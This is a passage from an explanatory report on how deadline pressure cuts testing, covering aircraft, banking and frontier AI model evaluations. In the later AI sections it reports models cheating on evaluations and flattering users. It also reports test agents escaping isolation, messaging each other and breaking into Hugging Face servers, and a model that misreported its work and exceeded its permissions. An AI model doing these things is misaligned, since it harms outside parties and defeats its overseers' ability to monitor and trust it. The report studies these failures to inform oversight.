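| Waive a failed criterion | The V-22 entered operational testing with known deficiencies | Whether the system is safe with the fault still in it |

Dropping a test leaves a gap in the records that anyone who checks them can see. When tests run in parallel with other work, gaps in testing are harder to spot because the records show that the system passed. Suppose testers approve the login system on Monday and programmers change the database behind it on Thursday. The login test still counts as a pass, even though it was run before the database changed.

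Simulation can also give false comfort. When the Navy's testers simulated a slow, steep approach in the V-22, the aircraft was falling at more than 3,000 feet a minute within three seconds. The simulator did give a warning about fast descents, but it left out the roll that made such a descent deadly, because its builders had no flight data from which to model it. The same problem limits any simulation of conditions that nobody has tried.

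### How waivers become normal

A waiver differs from the other cuts because testing has already found the fault, and the people who decide on the launch agree to accept it. This can be sensible. An aircraft that can't yet refuel in the air can still carry out many useful tests, and delaying all of them would waste time.

The V-22's managers requested and received 21 waivers before operational testing. Eleven covered serious deficiencies, such as an inadequate system for handling cargo. Nine covered requirements that the aircraft could not yet meet, such as flying in icing conditions. The last was for poor reliability and too many false alarms. The Navy also relaxed some requirements, for example by raising the distance allowed for a short take-off on land from 500 feet to 3,000. None of the waivers concerned vortex ring state, so they can't explain the Marana crash, but they did make the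 operational tests less realistic, as the Pentagon's test director said. TSB similarly lowered its target when its internet banking failed to handle the planned number of users in a test.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this becomes routine in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals in their joints, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, but accepted it after analysing it and deciding that the seals still had a safety margin. When damage appeared again, it was within the range they had come to expect. In 1985, after a worse case, managers made the seals a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint before each flight that followed. On a very cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed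 and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that each decision looked reasonable in the light of the one before. The popular explanation was that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. Nobody needed to break a rule, because pressure to keep flying had shaped what everyone regarded as normal.

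The safe returns were also weak evidence that the damage was acceptable, though each one seemed to confirm it. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster show with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below about 12 per cent a flight.

### Do cuts usually lead to failure?

These cases are well documented because they failed. If a company skips a test and nothing goes wrong, no committee investigates, and the engineers may not remember the decision a year later. Looking only at failures can therefore make skipping tests seem more dangerous than it is.

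To learn whether cutting tests is dangerous, researchers have to compare the failure rates of late projects that cut their testing and late projects that didn't. An inquiry into a single disaster doesn't give them that comparison. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 late projects cut their testing, and that 5 per cent of them fail, as do 5 per cent of the other 200. That makes 40 failures with cuts and ten without. Investigators would find cuts in four failures out of five, even though the cuts had made no difference. If they looked at four failures chosen at random, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that all four had cuts.

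In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort* (2009), Ning Nan and Donald Harter analysed software projects at a large international technology company. They expected moderate pressure to make teams more efficient and heavy pressure to make them less so, giving a U-shaped curve of effort against pressure. They found this curve for budget pressure. For schedule pressure, they found no significant effect of the kind they had predicted, and suggested that clients' involvement in the projects might have cancelled out the benefits.

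This weakens the claim that tight schedules always waste effort in the end, but it does not show that they are harmless to users. Nan and Harter adjusted their figures for software quality to isolate the effect on time and effort, and quality is what cuts to testing would damage.

Miikka Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers in *Time pressure in software engineering* (2020). Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure got more done per hour but produced worse work. Kuutila and colleagues also found conflicting results, and called for more research on when pressure helps and when it hurts. Experiments can't easily reproduce a three-year project that is six months late, though they can measure how many faults a reviewer misses in half the usual time.

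The research supports the modest conclusion that people often work faster to a deadline, but usually at lower quality. The extra speed is not worth it when lower quality means that a data centre goes untested or pilots don't know what their aircraft will do.

### Does testing cause the delay?

In 2011, the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, studied 67 programmes with significant delays or cost overruns to examine whether testing makes projects late, as programme managers often complain. In 56 of them, tests had revealed performance problems that the programme then had to deal with. Problems with running the tests, such as an unavailable test range, played a part in far fewer.

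The office had an interest in defending its own work, and it studied only programmes that were already in trouble. The result also does not prove that every fault was worth a delay, since some might have been tolerable in service. But it suggests that the usual complaint, that testing causes delays, is misdirected. If a test finds a broken radio, the radio was already broken, and if managers skip the test, soldiers will discover the fault instead.

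The GAO found that Pentagon managers had an incentive to avoid such discoveries. A failed test could make a programme look weak and expose it to budget cuts, which gave managers a reason to postpone the hard tests and say little about the results. Problems then surfaced late, when they cost the most to fix. The auditors had seen this in many weapons programmes, which suggests that the V-22's managers were responding to ordinary pressures rather than being unusually careless.

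### What waiting costs and what it buys

The V-22 programme eventually flew the kind of tests it had skipped, which gives an unusual view of what the skipped tests would have found. Carroll's *V-22 Starts High Rate of Descent Testing* reports that pilots began a series of fast descents in a specially instrumented aircraft in November 2002, and completed 13 test points in two consecutive flights. They increased the rate of descent step by step. Lewis reported that the aircraft entered vortex ring state at a descent rate of 2,000 feet a minute and a speed of 16 knots, and that the crew recovered by tilting the rotors forward.

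These flights showed that the manual's descent limit of 800 feet a minute left a good safety margin, and they gave pilots a way to recover if they exceeded it while high enough. The Marana crew, at 280 feet, might not have been high enough. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2005, almost five years later than planned, but most of that time went on other repairs and tests, and the descent flights accounted for only a small part of the delay. Ospreys have crashed since then for other reasons.

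British Airways moved its long-haul flights to Terminal 5 in stages from June 2008, rather than all at once, and the chaos of the March opening did not return. By then staff had also had more than two months to learn the building, and BAA had fixed many of the faults, so comparing the two moves can't show how much each change helped. Staff had gained much of their practice while passengers suffered the disruption.

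The Elizabeth line is the best-known recent launch that managers postponed partly for lack of testing. The delay cost Transport for London years of fares, but the opening was far less disorderly than Terminal 5's. However, the line is weak evidence for choosing to wait, because its stations and tunnels were unfinished on the original opening date, and it could not have opened then even if managers had accepted less testing.

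TSB could have delayed the launch, and published figures allow a rough estimate of what that would have cost. If the new platform was going to save £160 million a year, each month of delay would have cost about £13 million in lost savings. The failure cost £330 million, enough to pay for about 25 months of delay. Even if keeping the project team together had doubled the monthly cost, a year's delay would still have cost slightly less than the failure.

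The board could not know in April 2018 that the migration would fail, so a fairer calculation uses probabilities. A three-month delay would have cost about £40 million in lost savings, while a failed migration could cost £330 million. The delay would therefore have been justified if the extra testing lowered the chance of failure by at least 12 percentage points, since 40 divided by 330 is about 0.12. On these figures, testing could not have justified the delay if the chance of failure was only 5 per cent to begin with, but a test that halved a 30 per cent chance would have. TSB's board could not make this estimate because nobody had identified or reported the risk of leaving out the data-centre test.

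## How long are frontier AI models tested before release?

Since late 2024, outside evaluators have usually had between three days and four weeks with a frontier model before its developer released it. Developers test their own models for longer, starting during training. In both cases, much of the testing may be on earlier checkpoints, because the final version may be ready only a few days before the tests end.

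### Access, working time and time to act

A testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the last point at which its findings can still affect release. Published figures often count something else, such as days of access or days of work. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives the dates needed to distinguish these for OpenAI's o1-preview. METR received access on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing six days later, on 9 September. OpenAI released the model on 12 September, which left it three days to act on anything METR had found at the end.

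METR published a more detailed record of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, in November 2025:

- On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November, it received another one.
- On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final version.
- On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
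- On 14 November, METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation. It had ten days between first access and the draft, but only three after it learned which version was final and two after it learned of the bug. Except where METR refers to an early checkpoint, the results in its report date from after OpenAI's warning about the bug. METR published them on 19 November, so they took at most a week to produce. A one-week test that started on the same day would have ended before OpenAI identified the final version or mentioned the bug.

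### The published record

Most of the figures below come from miclchen, who collected them from system cards and evaluators' reports with an AI model's help, spot-checked some and advises readers to check the originals. METR confirms in its own accounts that it got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release and GPT-5 four weeks before. In the table, AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, SecureBio is an organisation that tests for biological risks, and red-teamers are people who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

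| Model | Released | Evaluator | Access or testing period | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | OpenAI began recruiting them about 7 months before release | Unknown |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | None: testing continued after release |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 3 days |
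| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | Little or none |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Unknown |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before release, three weeks of work | 6 days after preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI | 7 days at most | Unknown |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 10 days to a draft report | About 5 days |
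| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | About 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | 3 weeks at most |

The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days. For GPT-5, METR's access began 20 business days before release, the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. But it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release.

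miclchen's list stops in April 2026, and outside evaluators have tested several leading models since then. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and described what OpenAI had given it, including the final checkpoint, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. It did not state how long it had them. According to Anthropic, METR's tests of Mythos 5 were consistent with the company's view that the model remained well below its human engineers at AI research. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026 and done in partnership with the developer. A British government spokesperson confirmed that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported.

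### Why the figures may be unrepresentative

miclchen included only tests whose length somebody had published, and many models had outside tests of unknown length. This could bias the table in either direction. An evaluator who felt rushed has a reason to mention it, but so does a developer who allowed a month. Almost all of the entries also concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The one Google entry in miclchen's list is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which outside groups tested for "a number of weeks" in 2024.

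The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of effort. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, though it is a large investor in OpenAI and so hardly an independent evaluator. A small organisation can't do as much in the same time, and it may have nobody free when a model arrives. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements of public models or make it skip a release.

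Models also differ in how much testing they need. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on general release. If that is right, evaluators could reuse much of what they knew about Fable 5. A short test is less worrying for such a model than for one that can do something new.

### What evaluators can do in the time

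Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compare short and long evaluations with the same number of staff. They conclude that evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. In that time, evaluators can use existing prompts, attacks and public benchmarks to get a rough idea of what the model can do, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed.

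AISI had even less time with Opus 4.6, at three working days. Suppose a set of tests takes one day to run and the results take another to check. If the checks reveal a fault in the test software, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the tests on the third day, but has no time to check the new results.

In a week, testers can repeat their full set of tests once, or spend a few days attacking the model's safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had one week to test Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

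How much evaluators can achieve in three weeks depends heavily on what the developer tells them. METR's three-week test of o3 and o4-mini was fairly shallow and used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected the models to score higher with more elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.

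METR also spent three weeks on GPT-5 but learned much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI answered a list of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, attributed the improvement to greater access and better methods.

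Even with this approach, METR had to leave some checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max unfinished. It searched 385 test runs for cheating, reviewed 27 suspicious ones by hand and confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised its estimate of how long a task the model could complete from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. But METR did not complete a like-for-like comparison with OpenAI's own scaffold, called its sample of the model's reasoning very limited, and had to take OpenAI's answers to its questions on trust.

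Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators given 20 business days or more can build tests for a particular model, correct them and repeat them often enough for reliable statistics. But the developer's staff then have to support the evaluators for longer, the release may be delayed, and the model may change too much in the meantime for the results to apply.

Evaluators with several months can follow a model as it changes. GPT-4o's red-teamers tested versions from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. Reviewers can also examine the developer's whole argument that a model is safe, but METR's reviews of this kind came too late to affect Anthropic's release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. In May, METR (2026) published another,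 which concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research.

METR's main problem in testing GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, which more weeks alone would not have solved. The model cheated more often in METR's standard set-up than any other public model METR had tested. METR estimated that it could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, but the estimate rose to more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It also wanted to know whether training was teaching models to hide bad behaviour from the company's monitoring. METR said nobody could establish this with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

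### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model ten days after the second. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates suggest.

Apollo decided not to give any formal assessment because, according to Anthropic's system card, it would have needed further experiments that were expected to take significant time to develop. Standard tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested, and METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do so fairly easily.

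If Apollo had run its existing tests and reported no serious problems, readers might have taken the report as approval, even if the tests had little chance of finding them. Apollo avoided giving that impression by declining. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without the missing evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release decision but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

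### How long developers test their own models

When assessing a model, Anthropic considers both the trend across versions from different stages of training and the results for the versions it might release. Internal use can then add several weeks.

Early signs of strong capabilities in Claude Mythos Preview led Anthropic, for the first time, to review a model's behaviour for 24 hours before widespread internal use. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) covered the published test results on 8 April, a little over six weeks later. That period was much longer than any outside evaluator had with Opus 4.6, although staff spent part of it simply using the model for their work.

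The extra weeks helped Anthropic correct some early impressions. Some staff claimed at first that the model had made major research contributions by itself, but the claims did not hold up when Anthropic examined them, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Anthropic still discovered oversights late in the process that could have made it underestimate the model's capabilities and overestimate how well it could monitor the model's reasoning, and it was not confident that it had found every such problem. Six weeks may therefore also have been too short, at least for a model that was so much more capable than the last one.

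OpenAI now also requires tests before internal use. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass behavioural tests and then a period of restricted use before more of the company's staff could use them as programming agents. OpenAI also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, and Astra produced about half as many serious warnings. An outside evaluator could not repeat this comparison without OpenAI's records, even with more time.

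### From months to days at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. One tester told the newspaper, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

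Some of the criticism was about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training could make its models more useful for tasks such as developing biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then continued to train.

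OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no agreed standard for tests that involve extra training.

The later record only partly supports the newspaper's account. METR published its o3 results five days after the report appeared, following three weeks of work. It then got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, so its time with OpenAI's models did not keep shrinking, though it fell again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 fit the newspaper's description better. All the later windows in the table are much shorter than the two and a half months that red-teamers had with GPT-4o before its release.

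The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates how much testing time has fallen. The six months covers all of OpenAI's testing, and the system card did not state how long each outside expert had access, so a single evaluator might also have had only a few days with GPT-4.

OpenAI's point about automation is reasonable for tests that already exist, because a computer can run thousands of them overnight and repeat them whenever the model changes. But it can't run an experiment that nobody has designed yet, which was Apollo's difficulty with Opus 4.6.

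By 2026 OpenAI was promising more testing, and it called the work before GPT-5.6's general release its "most extensive evaluation period yet". That work combined human red-teamers with large-scale automated tests. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI also kept testing while a limited group used a preview. "Extensive" could mean more tests rather than more days, but the preview did add time before the full release.

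### Time to consider the results

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. The standard's designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups.

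McCaslin and colleagues point out that many teams do this work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes and misjudgments more likely. They also ask developers to identify the exact version tested and to report notable disagreements about what the results mean. Answers to these questions would let readers fill in many of the unknowns in the table. STREAM covers only how developers report their tests, so a company could comply fully even if its safety team had only one afternoon for testing, as long as it disclosed this.

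### Governments depend on agreements

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to the Financial Times (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). ITPro reported that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. AISI had previously received versions from several stages of development, and Anthropic had changed its safeguards in response to AISI's findings. Testing after release can still uncover faults, but customers are already using the model by then. The harm was limited in this case because Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations.

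The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that one refusal may not amount to a policy. But the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models has no power, and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

In the United States, agreements made in May 2026 give CAISI early access to new models. Before that, it had one week each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Earlier access will give it more useful testing time only if developers provide a near-final version and wait long enough before release to act on its findings.

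## What has gone wrong in AI testing done to a deadline?

Outsiders rarely learn how an AI company decided that it had tested a model enough. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because it has published detailed accounts of its mistakes and partly because its employees have talked to newspapers. In May 2024 the company squeezed a set of safety tests into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 it released and withdrew an update that made its chatbot flatter users, but no evidence links that update to a deadline. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into another company's computers during a test, and the link to a deadline depends on what two employees told the New York Times. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of its own test results.

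### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. One source complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

The tests were part of a new procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of many people. GPT-4o was the first big opportunity to use the procedure. Outside red-teamers had been attacking versions of the model since early March, so GPT-4o received more testing than just that week's.

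A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that they took one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. Both sides agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether this made the tests worse.

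The team had tried to limit the damage by preparing early. A few weeks before the launch it began rehearsing, so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April its representative had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

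This was a sensible way to keep a launch date without committing to release a particular version, and TSB had nothing like it when its new platform failed. But the approach could work only if testers found the problem within the week and somebody recognised how serious it was. The team had warned the advisers who would review the results that there would be little time for analysis.

No catastrophe of the kind the tests covered followed the launch. That is weak evidence that a week of testing was enough, because employees had expected the model to pass anyway, and a model with little dangerous ability would pass a poor test as well as a good one.

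Two former employees thought the problem went beyond this launch. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days afterwards and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but the Financial Times reported the following April that some testers had less than a week to test newer models.

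### The update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

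According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

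OpenAI had tested the combined version in three ways:

- Automated tests on fixed sets of questions gave generally good results, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers held conversations with the model. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery as the problem.

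The company had good numbers but also a vague feeling that something was wrong with the update. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

A longer user trial would probably not have changed the result. OpenAI judged such trials partly by how often people clicked thumbs-up, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of click. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, however many people take part. The uniform bags that BAA used in its tests at Heathrow may have misled it in much the same way.

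There is no evidence that a deadline caused this failure. OpenAI did not mention one in its account, and it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Staff may still have had an internal target date, which OpenAI would have had little reason to mention when explaining its own mistake. But the published facts are enough to explain the release without a deadline, because they show that OpenAI measured the wrong thing and then trusted the results over its experts.

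The tests that could block an OpenAI release had focused mostly on harm done by malicious users. After the rollback, OpenAI promised that deception, unreliability and personality problems could also block a release, even if the evidence was hard to quantify and the user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give expert testers more weight, try some models on volunteers first and tell users about the known limitations of even small updates.

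### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says the agents were largely trying to cheat on the test. It says they obtained some private data from Hugging Face and got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, but did not affect the data of OpenAI's own customers.

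OpenAI had several warnings, which appear in Axios' report and in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which they were allowed to do.
- On 27 June monitoring software raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the agents' messages but decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation.
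- On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff opened an investigation the next day, removed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume.
- By 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and the next day it connected them to the attack.

OpenAI admitted in its August technical report that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. It said the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand how much they mattered. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) treated this timeline as the most interesting part of the report. But OpenAI is the only source for most of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes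 that the company asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, a period that began after the first three warnings.

The launch-date explanation comes from a New York Times article of 29 September, which DT Next republished, and not from OpenAI. Months before the attack, two employees told executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

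An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He acknowledged that its security practices needed to improve faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. In the remarks quoted, he neither confirmed nor denied that executives put the release schedule first. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it had seen messages in which employees raised their concerns.

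It is therefore reasonable to believe that executives had a release date in mind when they turned down a request for better monitoring. Showing that the date caused the break-in would also require evidence that the employees were warning about the same series of tests, and that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the agents. It is also unclear whether the model that did most of the damage had a launch date of its own. OpenAI's July announcement, as quoted by Transformer, called it a "pre-release model", but in August the company said it was a research model that it had never intended to release. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI says it runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs for deployment.

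Other companies' experience suggests that OpenAI's schedule was not the whole explanation. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models attacked outside computers during tests. These companies may have been equally rushed, but they may also have made the same technical mistake of underestimating what their models could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, blamed poor security and sloppy training at OpenAI in particular, though he thought its rivals were not much better.

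### When the test does the harm

In most industries, the harm from skipping a test comes after launch, when people use the faulty product. The AI agents harmed Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if an aircraft had fallen out of the sky on a test flight and landed on people who weren't even passengers. The Marines who died in the V-22 were taking part in its tests, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's.

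Testers accepted some of this risk because they wanted to find out the most a model can do, which often means switching off the safeguards that would make it refuse. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for this test (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on their public versions when they broke into three companies. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that switching off cyber safeguards and doing too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he did not say which.

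Some safeguards make a model refuse a task, while others monitor it and stop it if it leaves the test environment. Testers have to remove refusals to measure the model's full ability, but they can usually leave the monitoring on. OpenAI said in September that, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards it used on public models at the time would have prevented the incident. OpenAI was responsible for the incident and ran the tests itself, so the result needs outside confirmation, but it suggests that the employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

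A longer test can be more dangerous if the testers have not contained the model properly. If one test run in 100,000 leads to a break-in, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and a test of 40,000 runs has about a 33 per cent chance. Monitoring that stops nine out of ten such attempts would reduce the chance in the longer test to about 4 per cent. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but OpenAI's agents shared what they had discovered, so one agent's success could help many others.

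A company in a hurry can thus do harm by starting a test before it has finished preparations such as isolating the model, setting up monitoring and checking the tasks, as well as by ending the test too soon. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this test, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Agents that could not find a legitimate answer rarely gave up, and some took increasing risks. A limit on how long they could keep trying might have reduced the danger without adding days of testing.

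### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not, because the model had done badly in internal tests. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the work it had permission to do without asking for further instructions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

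OpenAI had built the model to finish difficult tasks with less human help, and it had become less likely to abandon them. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to those limits or for reporting its actions to users.

This time the testers knew what to look for. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had published new alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers could therefore compare a result for the newer model with one for the older model. The testers of the flattering update had no such measurement and could report only that something felt wrong.

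OpenAI itself decided to cancel the release after its own researchers raised concerns, and it announced the cancellation even though its developer conference was the next day. But the circumstances made caution easier. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models after an incident on 20 September, in which a different model got onto the internet without permission, and it was under investigation over Hugging Face. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The case shows that OpenAI will cancel a release when another incident would be very damaging, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would do so in a year without such problems.

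Independent scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but most of those quoted wanted more than a voluntary process. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had decided. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed would not necessarily remove the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits and thought talk of slowing down was a distraction.

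Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. He added that a group of agents can behave in ways that testers would not predict from testing each one alone.

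Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The scrapped release had been planned for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the original date. OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable models, this time without internet access.

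The new model did not clearly solve both problems. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't measure how much the new model improved on the cancelled one.

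### Missed problems and overridden warnings

Extra days of testing can help if staff have not yet found a problem, but will achieve little if they have found it and their managers carry on regardless.

| Case | Evidence that a date mattered | What staff noticed in time | What OpenAI did |
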